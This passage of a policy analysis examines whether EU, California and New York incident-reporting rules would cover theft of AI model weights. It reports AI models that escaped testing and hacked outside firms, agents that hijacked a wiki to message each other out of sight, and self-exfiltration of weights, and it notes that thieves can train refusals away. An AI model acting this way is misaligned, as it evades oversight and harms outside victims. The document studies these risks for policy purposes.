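# Cross-border cybersecurity incident notification as a template for AI weight breaches

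## What a weight breach is and what notifying other states would mean

A weight breach occurs when someone accesses, copies or releases the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model without authorisation. The weights are the numbers the model learns during training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. States already have channels for telling each other about cyberattacks, including the reporting rules of the European Union (EU), a set of United Nations (UN) norms and the working ties between national response teams. They set these up with power grids, hospitals and government networks in mind. It is an open question whether the same channels would carry news of stolen weights quickly enough and to the right people.

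### Why stolen weights differ from most stolen data

Making a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, takes a great deal of data, specialist work and computing. In its study of how to protect weights, the American research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the reason to steal a model is still that running it costs far less than making it.

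As with any stolen file, the owner of stolen weights still has the original, which is one reason the theft can go unnoticed, and can't get the copy back. With most stolen data, though, the owner can make the copy less useful, as banks do by cancelling card numbers and companies do by resetting passwords. A thief who steals a machine's blueprints still has to build the machine, but weights are the finished product and run equally well in the thief's data centre.

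When a model's weights are stolen, its owner loses the ability to cut off access, as an incident at Anthropic helps illustrate. In April 2026 the company learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model on the company's servers. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. It could do that because nobody had copied the weights from the machines it controlled. If the contractors had copied them, withdrawing the key would not have stopped them from running the model elsewhere.

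A thief who has the weights can also escape the model's safeguards. Some safeguards run alongside the model on the developer's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts, and bans on abusive customers. A thief doesn't have to install these. Others are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a thief can train the model further, unobserved, until it stops refusing. RAND judged that once an attacker has the weights, using the model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible".

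The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND noted that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Easier monitoring matters for notification because a company can only report a theft it has noticed.

### Who might take weights

RAND listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. When a state warns others of a breach, the method usually matters less than who ends up with the copy and what they want to do with it.

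A state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, and it may well have the data centres to run the model at scale. Other governments might not notice until someone used the model against them, and perhaps not even then. Criminals are more likely to draw attention to the theft. They may demand a ransom, in which case the company learns of the breach from them, or they may sell the weights, which puts more copies in more countries.

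Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse access they already have. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider may act alone, out of grievance or conviction, or may be working for a foreign government. The kinds of attack RAND lists include bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. A company that discovers a leak by an employee may therefore be unable to say in its first report whether a state is behind it.

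A company can release weights by accident. An engineer might misconfigure a server or forget a copy of the weights on a machine with weaker protection. The company then knows what it exposed and for how long, but it may not know who downloaded it.

Finally, a model could exfiltrate itself by copying its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. This is less far-fetched than it used to be. In July 2026 it became public that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*), although hacking a company's systems is different from a model copying its own weights to them. If a model did exfiltrate itself, there might be no human holding the copy, and the search would have to focus on computers that can run it.

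RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither was a known theft by a state, and as of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

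A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. The most capable state attackers use software flaws that nobody else has found yet, and RAND cited an earlier estimate that outsiders take a median of five years to discover such a flaw after an attacker does. A victim could easily be unaware of a theft, or could know about it and not disclose it.

### Distillation is something else

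News reports about China "stealing" American AI are mostly about distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions, often through ordinary customer accounts, and trains a different model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities but has its own weights, and the original weights never leave the developer's servers.

As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large volumes of data out through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that China-based AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn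 China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The warning concerned six companies and four model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok), according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

RAND's study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft, so its list of attacks includes distillation. For notification, it makes more sense to treat distillation and theft separately. A developer that detects distillation can stop it by closing the accounts, and the distiller is left with a partial imitation of the model. The loss also rarely occurs at a single moment, so it is unclear when a reporting period would start. A weight breach does occur at a specific moment, even if the company discovers it late, and afterwards someone else has the whole model.

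### How well the leading companies protect their weights

RAND's study also contains the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. It sorts attackers into five categories, each with all the abilities of the one below, and defines five matching security levels. A company at level 3 can protect its weights against the third category of attacker but not the fourth. Level 1 is roughly what an average technology company achieves with widely available tools. Level 3 should hold against organised cybercriminals and other attackers without state backing. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state attackers, with level 5 reserved for the rare operations on which a government spends very heavily.

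The step from 3 to 4 is large. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond the three lower categories of attacker but feasible for states, so a company worried only about criminals has little reason to defend against them. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place.

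On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither is fully at level 3.

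The exact rating matters less than it might seem, because Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report, as Faisal notes, that its safeguards did not yet cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. By its account, every other frontier developer falls short in the same way. These gaps can't be closed quickly. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports Rosen's remedies, which are to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. All of these could slow the development of new models. So for at least some years, governments should plan for the possibility that a capable state takes a frontier model's weights.

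### From the company to other governments

Suppose that it happens and the company notices. For another country to be able to do anything about it, the news has to pass along a chain with three links:

1. The company tells a government. The state whose authorities first receive the report is the home state.
2. The home state tells other governments, the receiving states.
3. The receiving states act on what they have heard.

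The home state may differ from the state where the company has its headquarters. If an American developer keeps a copy of its weights in an Irish data centre and a thief takes that copy, the first report might go to the Irish authorities.

Parts of the first link already exist on a voluntary basis. Anthropic writes in its *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026), which covers hackers' misuse of its models, that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and the company itself judged what was appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced in April 2026 that they would share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Because that arrangement is between companies, a rival developer might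 learn of a theft before any foreign government did.

In most countries the natural recipient of the company's report is a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), also known by the older name computer emergency response team (CERT). A CSIRT receives incident reports, works out how the intruder got in, advises the victim on how to remove the intruder, and warns other organisations that may be next. Its warnings rely heavily on indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let others search their own systems for the same attacker. National CSIRTs also know their counterparts abroad, so they are obvious candidates for the second link as well.

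A CSIRT would know how to handle the break-in that leads to a weight theft, because it is an ordinary intrusion. The work on an ordinary intrusion is largely over once the attacker is out and the systems are running again. But after a weight theft, the developer's systems may never have stopped running, and most of the danger lies in what the thief does with the copy, possibly months later and in another country. Indicators of compromise don't help much with that. A useful notice to another government would also have to include what the model can do, whether the thief got all or only part of the weights, how much hardware the model needs to run, and who probably has the copy.

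Other states have good reasons to want such a notice. The thief may use the model against them, and some of what frontier models can now do would affect everyone. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. A government whose banks and ministries rely on the same encryption would want to know if a hostile actor had obtained a model capable of such discoveries, so that it could replace the weakest systems first. Without the government's knowledge, the intruder may also have routed the data through servers on its territory, or may be renting computers there to run the model. If the country has its own AI developers, the same intruder may already be inside their networks.

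The home state could tell everyone at once through a public announcement, as the three US agencies did with distillation in September. This is fast and leaves no one out, but it also reveals to the thief what the victim knows and alerts would-be buyers that there is something to buy. A confidential notice avoids both problems, but someone then has to decide which governments receive it, how soon, and with whom they may share it.

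States have faced versions of this problem in three other fields. In cybersecurity, companies covered by the EU's NIS2 Directive must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, while the UN norms on sharing information are voluntary. The 1986 Early Notification Convention, for nuclear accidents, and the International Health Regulations, for disease outbreaks, both require their parties to report certain events. For weight breaches, the cyber channels already have staff who understand break-ins and talk to each other routinely. The nuclear and health rules focus on harm that may cross a border, which is closer to what a receiving state needs to know about stolen weights.

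## How a company reports an incident under the EU's NIS2 Directive

In the EU, companies covered by NIS2 have a legal duty to report significant incidents to government. Because NIS2 is a directive, it binds member states, which must each pass a law that binds companies. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Article 23 of *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (EUR-Lex, 2022) sets out the reporting procedure, which is much the same for every company covered. Whether NIS2 covers AI developers, and whether a theft that interrupts no service counts as significant, are separate legal questions.

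The company reports to the national CSIRT or to the regulator for its sector, which must forward the report to the CSIRT on receipt. National laws can require more. In the Netherlands a company has to report to both, according to *Cyberbeveiligingswet Meldplicht*, a leaflet from the Dutch cybersecurity centre (NCSC). Most companies report in the state where they are established. Cloud and data-centre providers often operate in many states, so Article 26 assigns each provider to one, normally the state where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. A cloud provider that makes those decisions in France would normally report there, even if an intruder copied files from its servers in Ireland.

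### The stages of a report

| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware of the significant incident | Whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act; whether the incident could have a cross-border impact |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Updates to the early warning; a first assessment of severity and impact; indicators of compromise, where available |
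| Intermediate report | Whenever the CSIRT or regulator asks | Relevant news on the state of the incident |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | A detailed description; the likely type of threat or root cause; measures taken and still under way; any cross-border impact |
| Progress report | When the final report falls due, if the incident is still running | The position so far; the final report follows within a month of the company's handling of the incident |

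The early warning contains little information because the company usually doesn't know much yet. A day after discovering an intruder, it may not know how the intruder got in or what they took, and the people who could find out are busy trying to remove the intruder. A long form would take them away from that work, or give the company a reason to delay reporting until it was sure. Even a bare warning is useful to a CSIRT, which can, for example, start looking for a common cause if two hospitals report trouble on the same morning.

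The company must flag any suspected attack and any possible cross-border impact, which helps the CSIRT work out who else may need to know. An attacker, unlike a failed hard disk, may well threaten other companies, and a cross-border impact means that other governments may have to act. Suspicion is enough for the first flag and possibility for the second, so the company doesn't have to name the attacker or show that anyone abroad has suffered harm.

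The company should have a rough idea of the damage by the 72-hour notification, which also includes any indicators of compromise it has found. Both deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident, so if it uses the full 24 hours for its early warning, it has two days left for the notification. Trust service providers, which issue the certificates behind electronic signatures, among other things, must send the notification itself within 24 hours when an incident affects their trust services. Many other systems depend on these certificates, so the rule is a precedent for a shorter deadline when a breach puts outsiders at risk.

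The intermediate report has no fixed date. The CSIRT can request one when it wants to know the incident's status, so companies do not have to write regular updates. The final report is the first in which the company has to explain the incident, and the root cause it gives only has to be the one "likely" to have triggered it.

A company's 24 hours to report start when it becomes aware of a significant incident, but NIS2 doesn't define when that is, which is a weakness of the scheme. Noticing odd traffic on a network isn't enough to start the 24 hours, so a security team that spends a week finding out whether an alert is real can argue that they began at the end of that week. The deadline is still tighter than the one in the first NIS Directive, which required reports "without undue delay" and gave no number of hours. Some states turned that into "immediately", others into 24 hours, and others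 copied the phrase.

### What the company gets back and what it risks

The CSIRT or regulator must reply to the company without undue delay, and within 24 hours of receiving the early warning where possible, so the company can't count on having help by then. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes this duty to reply as new in NIS2. The reply must include initial feedback. If the company asks, it also gets advice on limiting the damage and further technical support from the CSIRT. If the authorities suspect a crime, they must explain how to report it to the police.

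Companies often worry that a report will be used against them. Article 23, as published on EUR-Lex, provides that "The mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability." This protects only the act of reporting, so a company remains liable for whatever it did wrong beforehand. If the report reveals that it left a known flaw unpatched for a year, nothing in the article stops a regulator from following that up. The clause also wouldn't bind a court in the United States, where a developer's shareholders might sue.

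Companies that break the reporting rules can be fined. For "essential" entities, broadly the large companies in the most critical sectors, Article 34 requires the maximum fine to be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the other companies, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. Compliance Kit's *NIS2UmsuCG*, a guide to the German law, also lists the €10 million and €7 million figures. The percentages matter more for a large AI developer, as 2% of €10 billion in sales is €200 million. The Dutch lawyer van Druten (2026) warns in *The Dutch Cybersecurity Act will enter into force on 15 August 2026* that directors in the Netherlands may also face personal liability if their organisation fails to act.

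### Customers, the public and voluntary reports

Where appropriate, a company must tell its customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm its service. If a significant cyber threat could affect customers, the company must tell them how they can protect themselves and, where appropriate, what the threat is.

Neither duty extends beyond the company's customers. That works for a power company, because its customers are the people who lose electricity. After a weight theft, the developer's customers would probably notice no change in the service, while the people a thief attacks with the model may never have been customers. However, if disclosure is in the public interest, a CSIRT or regulator may inform the public, or make the company do so, after consulting the company.

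Article 30 also allows voluntary reports through the same channel. A company under NIS2 can report minor incidents, threats and near misses, which are events that could have compromised data or systems but didn't. Organisations outside NIS2 can report significant incidents, threats and near misses. The authorities must follow the same procedure as for mandatory reports, although they may deal with the mandatory ones first. So an AI developer outside NIS2 could already report a theft of model weights and expect a reply.

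Reports of near misses would be especially valuable for protecting AI weights, because an attacker who fails at one developer may well try another. There is some evidence that voluntary reports pick up attacks. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national response team, writes in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that voluntary reports in Austria show a much higher rate of malicious activity than mandatory ones. His data were collected under the first NIS Directive in one fairly small state, so the pattern may not hold under NIS2 or in other countries.

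### How it works in practice

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass national laws implementing NIS2, and most missed the deadline. In *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024), the European Commission announced proceedings against 23 of the 27. By March 2026 five still had not passed their laws, according to Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026). Luxembourg's law took effect in May. In July the Commission took the remaining four, Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked the court to impose a lump sum and daily penalties until they comply, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

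The Dutch law has been in force since 15 August, according to the government notice *Cbw and Wwke enter into force today* (Digital Government, 2026). France is close to passing its law. LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed the bill by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text. The bill would raise the number of organisations with stricter cybersecurity duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. Ireland is further behind. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2 December 2026) reports that the government had only just secured approval to publish a bill. In March, Spain was the only late state that had not yet sent a draft to parliament.

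In early December 2026, neither France nor Ireland had a NIS2 law in force, so companies there had only older, narrower reporting duties. This gap matters for AI because Mistral is French and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

Even where the laws are in force, companies have had to fill in different forms in different countries. On 26 May 2026 the NIS Cooperation Group, made up of the member states, the Commission and ENISA, agreed on common templates. The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) says the Commission plans to make them mandatory through an implementing act, a type of detailed EU rule.

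Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* (2026) points out that the templates standardise what companies write but leave the separate national portals in place. Its example is a cloud provider that has to report the same attack to the authorities of several states. That example is doubtful, because Article 26 gives one state jurisdiction over a cloud provider, but a company in another sector with subsidiaries in several countries could well have to do so.

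The published figures make it hard to tell how well companies are reporting. Each state sends ENISA an anonymised summary every three months, and ENISA publishes combined statistics through the online tool on its *Incident reporting* page. In 2025 malicious actions overtook system failures, which had been the main cause of reported incidents for years. There may have been more attacks, or states may have changed what they count. Lendl, who saw ENISA present the numbers to the other national teams, complained that it gave no explanation. He had also heard from a mid-sized state that it receives even fewer reports than Austria, so a small country with a low reporting threshold could outweigh larger ones in the combined statistics. He concluded that the data aren't fit for making decisions.

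ENISA's 2025 threat report gives a larger figure of nearly 4,900 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*, that figure includes both attacks reported by states and publicly known ones, so it isn't a count of notifications.

Belgium received 635 notifications in 2025, fewer than two a day but nearly 70% more than in 2024. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) attributes the increase partly to stricter reporting rules, including NIS2, and partly to more attacks and better detection. By comparison, companies across the EU report more than 400 personal data breaches a day under the General Data Protection Regulation, according to a survey cited in Bloomberg Law's *Companies’ Reporting of Cyber Incidents in EU Jumped in 2025* (2026). At Belgium's volume, a CSIRT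 should easily notice a report of stolen weights, provided someone there recognises what it means.

### Reporting a weight breach in stages

The staged approach would suit a weight breach in any sector, because the company faces the same uncertainty. On the first day, a developer may know only that several terabytes have left its network for an unfamiliar server. It may not know whether the files contained all the weights, whether the thief can decrypt them, or whether the employee whose account sent them was working for a foreign state. If the law demanded a full account, the report would arrive late. The company could instead send an early warning based on suspicion within a day, then correct it in the 72-hour notification if the files turn out to be something else.

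The contents of the notification would need to change for stolen weights. The cross-border flag is useful for ordinary incidents because many of them stay within one country. A copy of a model can run anywhere, so the flag would nearly always be "yes" and would give the CSIRT no new information.

An AI developer reporting stolen weights could put more into its first report than NIS2 requires. A company hit by ransomware has to work out the damage during the incident, but a developer has usually tested what its model can do before the theft. It also knows what hardware the model needs. It could keep a short description of each model on file and attach the right one to the early warning, with almost no extra work during the emergency.

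The existing forms have no obvious place for such a description. ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS V2 Manual* shows the fields that national authorities fill in for their summaries, including the number of users affected, how long the service was unavailable, and whether the organisation could still provide it during the disruption. A theft of weights might affect no users and never interrupt the service, so an official who sorted incidents by these fields would put a very serious theft near the bottom. The forms also have free-text boxes, but a warning there helps only if someone reads it. If the Commission makes the common templates mandatory, it could fix this for the whole EU by adding a few questions to one document.

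The last stage, the final report, fits weight breaches worst. NIS2 defines incident handling as preventing, detecting, analysing and containing an incident, responding to it and recovering from it. A developer could reasonably say it had done all of this once the intruder was out and the flaw closed, and send its final report a month after the notification. If the weights turned up for sale eight months later, no stage of Article 23 would require the company to report it. The company could do so voluntarily, but a rule written for weights should require a further report whenever the company learns something new about who has the copy or what they are doing with it.

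## Which laws would make the theft of model weights reportable

A 24-hour reporting deadline applies to stolen weights only if the law covers the developer and the theft meets its definition of a reportable incident. Legislators based most of these definitions on visible harm, such as a death or a hospital losing power, but a theft of weights may cause no such harm for months. One EU code of practice lists the theft of weights as reportable in itself, but signing it is voluntary. The binding rule that fits best is one the European Commission wrote for cloud companies, data centres and similar businesses.

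### The general test in NIS2

Under Article 23(3) of NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the company's services, financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people or organisations.

A weight breach easily counts as an "incident", because the definition published by EUR-Lex includes any event that compromises the confidentiality of data. It is harder to show that the incident is significant, since the service keeps running and the financial loss depends on what the thief does with the copy. The "could cause" wording helps, since a thief could plainly do considerable damage with a model that is good at hacking. But the developer would have to predict what an unknown thief will do to unknown victims and accept that its own prediction creates a legal duty, so a company that would rather not report has plenty of room to conclude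 that the theft was not significant.

NIS2 has no sector for AI developers, but it lists research organisations that aim to turn applied research into commercial products. That describes some AI labs fairly well, and those labs would face the general test. Most large developers, however, sell access to their models over the internet and are more likely to fall under NIS2 as cloud providers, for which the Commission has replaced the general test with specific criteria.

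### The stricter rules for cloud and data-centre companies

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which applies to cloud providers, data-centre providers and several other kinds of digital company. Meeting any one of them makes an incident significant. Four matter for weights:

- The incident has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets (Article 3(1)(b)).
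- It has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower (Article 3(1)(a)).
- A suspected malicious action has compromised data related to the provision of a cloud service (Article 7(c)) or a data-centre service (Article 8(c)).
- Someone has compromised physical access to a data centre (Article 8(d)).

The trade-secret criterion fits best. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant field, has commercial value because it is secret, and is reasonably protected by whoever controls it. The weights of a closed frontier model should meet all three conditions, though weights published for anyone to download do not. Because the definition requires reasonable protection, a company that guarded its weights very badly could argue that they were never a trade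 secret and that it had nothing to report. Few companies would want to argue this publicly, since it would also weaken any lawsuit against the thief.

This criterion doesn't depend on who took the weights or why, so it would cover theft by a spy or a disgruntled employee, as well as a model copying itself out. Because "could cause" is enough, it would also cover an engineer leaving the weights on an open server, even if the company couldn't show that anyone had downloaded them.

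The financial loss criterion may be just as useful. The European Commission counts forensic work, legal advice, staff overtime and lost revenue towards the loss, but not fines or later security upgrades. Investigating the theft of a frontier model would probably cost more than the €500,000 threshold, so a developer could reach it without valuing the weights.

Articles 7(c) and 8(c) set no minimum number of affected users, but they require a suspected malicious action. An accidental exposure of service data falls under a separate criterion, which applies only if the exposure affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. A leak of weights might not affect any users. It is also doubtful whether the weights of an unreleased model are "related to the provision" of any service.

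The regulation's preamble also partly clarifies when a company becomes "aware" of an incident, which NIS2 leaves unclear. Once a company detects something suspicious, or hears of it from a customer, an authority or a journalist, it must assess the event in a timely manner. It becomes aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. A developer that sees terabytes leaving its network therefore has some time, but not unlimited time, to check what the data is.

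### When an AI developer is a cloud provider

This helps only if the regulation covers the developer. NIS2 defines a cloud service as one that lets customers administer on demand, and access remotely, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses, so they qualify whatever the status of their models. It is less clear whether a company whose main product is a chatbot or an API qualifies.

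The directive's preamble lists software as a service among the forms of cloud computing. A model behind an API looks a lot like that, because customers use it when they want, share the same machines and pay for what they use. But someone who sends a question to a chatbot doesn't administer any computing resources. A developer that also lets customers train and host their own versions of its models is closer to the definition. A court or regulator could reasonably decide that a plain chatbot is a cloud computing service or that it isn't.

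The data-centre rules are narrower still, covering only companies that provide data-centre services to others. The preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, so a developer that builds one solely to train its models would not count as a data-centre provider.

Many developers rent their computers from a cloud company, which could leave a gap in reporting. If a thief uses an engineer's stolen password to copy a developer's weights from a rented server, the cloud company can say that its service worked as intended and that the trade secret belonged to its customer. The developer can say that it isn't a cloud provider. They might both be right, in which case neither would have to report the theft under these rules. If the thief broke in through a flaw in the cloud company's systems, the company would find it much harder to argue that Article 7(c) doesn't apply.

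### Where an American developer would report

A provider's "main establishment" is usually the EU state where it makes its cybersecurity decisions, but American developers often make theirs in the United States. Under Article 26, the main establishment is then the state where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if that can't be determined, the EU state where it has the most employees. A company that offers services in the EU without an establishment there must appoint a representative, and it falls under the jurisdiction of the state where the representative is based.

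These rules may well put a developer whose largest European office is in Dublin under the jurisdiction of Ireland, which still has no law implementing NIS2. The Commission's regulation already applies there directly, but it only defines which incidents are significant. The duty to report them has to come from Irish law. Such a developer could therefore have a clearly significant incident and no duty under NIS2 to report it.

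Whether a theft must be reported may also depend on corporate structure. The criterion in Article 3(1)(b) covers only trade secrets "of the relevant entity". If an Irish subsidiary sells the service to Europeans while its American parent owns the weights and stores them in Texas, the subsidiary could argue that the stolen trade secret wasn't its own. The argument is weaker if the parent itself provides the service in Europe, because NIS2's definition of an incident has no geographical limit.

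### The EU AI Act and its definition of harm

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places specific duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, whether or not those companies are cloud providers. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

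Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

1. a person's death or serious harm to their health;
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The bigger problem for weights is that harm must already have happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a study of when AI incidents should reach governments, finds that all four categories have this requirement, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A developer could try to treat the theft itself as serious harm to property, but it would still have its weights,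 and a theft from a storage server may not be an incident "of an AI system".

The Commission's code of practice for these companies goes further. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Measure 9.3 of the chapter sets a different deadline for each kind of incident. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They have five days to report cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The prefix "(self-)" extends the rule to a model that copies itself out, and a breach is reportable even if no one was hurt.

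Five days is slow compared with NIS2's 24 hours, and a thief could make many copies in that time. But the follow-up requirement suits weight breaches better than NIS2's final report does, because the company has to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It would be hard to call the incident resolved while a thief still has the weights.

The code's weakness is that it is not legally binding. Providers can decline to sign it and show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as Meta chose to do in 2025. A non-signatory could then argue from Article 3(49) that without harm there is no serious incident. OpenAI has signed the whole code. A signatory that ignored Measure 9.3 could no longer use the code to show compliance, but the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act itself before fining it.

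Reporting so far has been mixed. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the incident dated from the spring and the company confirmed it only in September, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, involving the software package service RubyGems, when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to be reportable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

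Outside researchers discovered the wiki incident because the agents left about 18,000 posts on a public site. A thief who copies weights leaves nothing like that for outsiders to find, so the AI Office would depend on the developer to notice and report the theft.

### Models that nobody has released

The weights most worth stealing may belong to an unreleased model. TNW points out that Article 55 applies once a company places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test.

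Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that OpenAI had to report the July incident in which its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. A theft of unreleased weights could well fall outside it. Hugging Face was an outside victim, whereas a quiet theft may have none for a long time, and the model may never have been on the market.

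*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), however, argues that models a company uses only internally may still fall under the Act. That reading would matter a great deal for weight theft, because developers often use their strongest models internally before release. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer would have a respectable legal argument for not reporting the theft of an unreleased model.

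### California's requirement of resulting harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers weight theft. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One of the four categories is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues also list property damage, which would broaden the condition, but theft that caused none of these harms would still not be reportable under this category.

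Suppose a thief copies a model in March and sells it, and in November someone uses it to attack a hospital abroad and a patient dies. The theft becomes reportable only after the death, and only if the developer learns of it and can link it to the stolen copy. The investigators at the hospital may not know which model the attacker used, and the developer may not know about the attack. The developer might therefore never have to report the theft, and any report would come too late to help the hospital.

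SB 53 has a faster deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This doesn't solve the problem, because the deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, so legislators clearly had the danger in mind, but they didn't require a report when the protection fails.

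Only one category of incident in SB 53 can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report that a model tricked it and copied its own weights to an outside server, but would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service took the same weights unless somebody was injured or killed.

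New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) now all use the same definition of such an incident. New York's earlier definition was better. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 counted the theft or escape of weights as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill after lawmakers promised to bring it closer to California's law, and the resulting changes narrowed the weight-theft trigger.

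GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. This is the only public test of the threshold, and it suggests that officials read it strictly. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable even if no harm has followed, and that a broad trigger is reasonable because these laws require little more than a date and a short summary. That seems right, because a developer could write such a report in an hour, and thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough that the reports would not overwhelm the state.

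### What the US federal government requires

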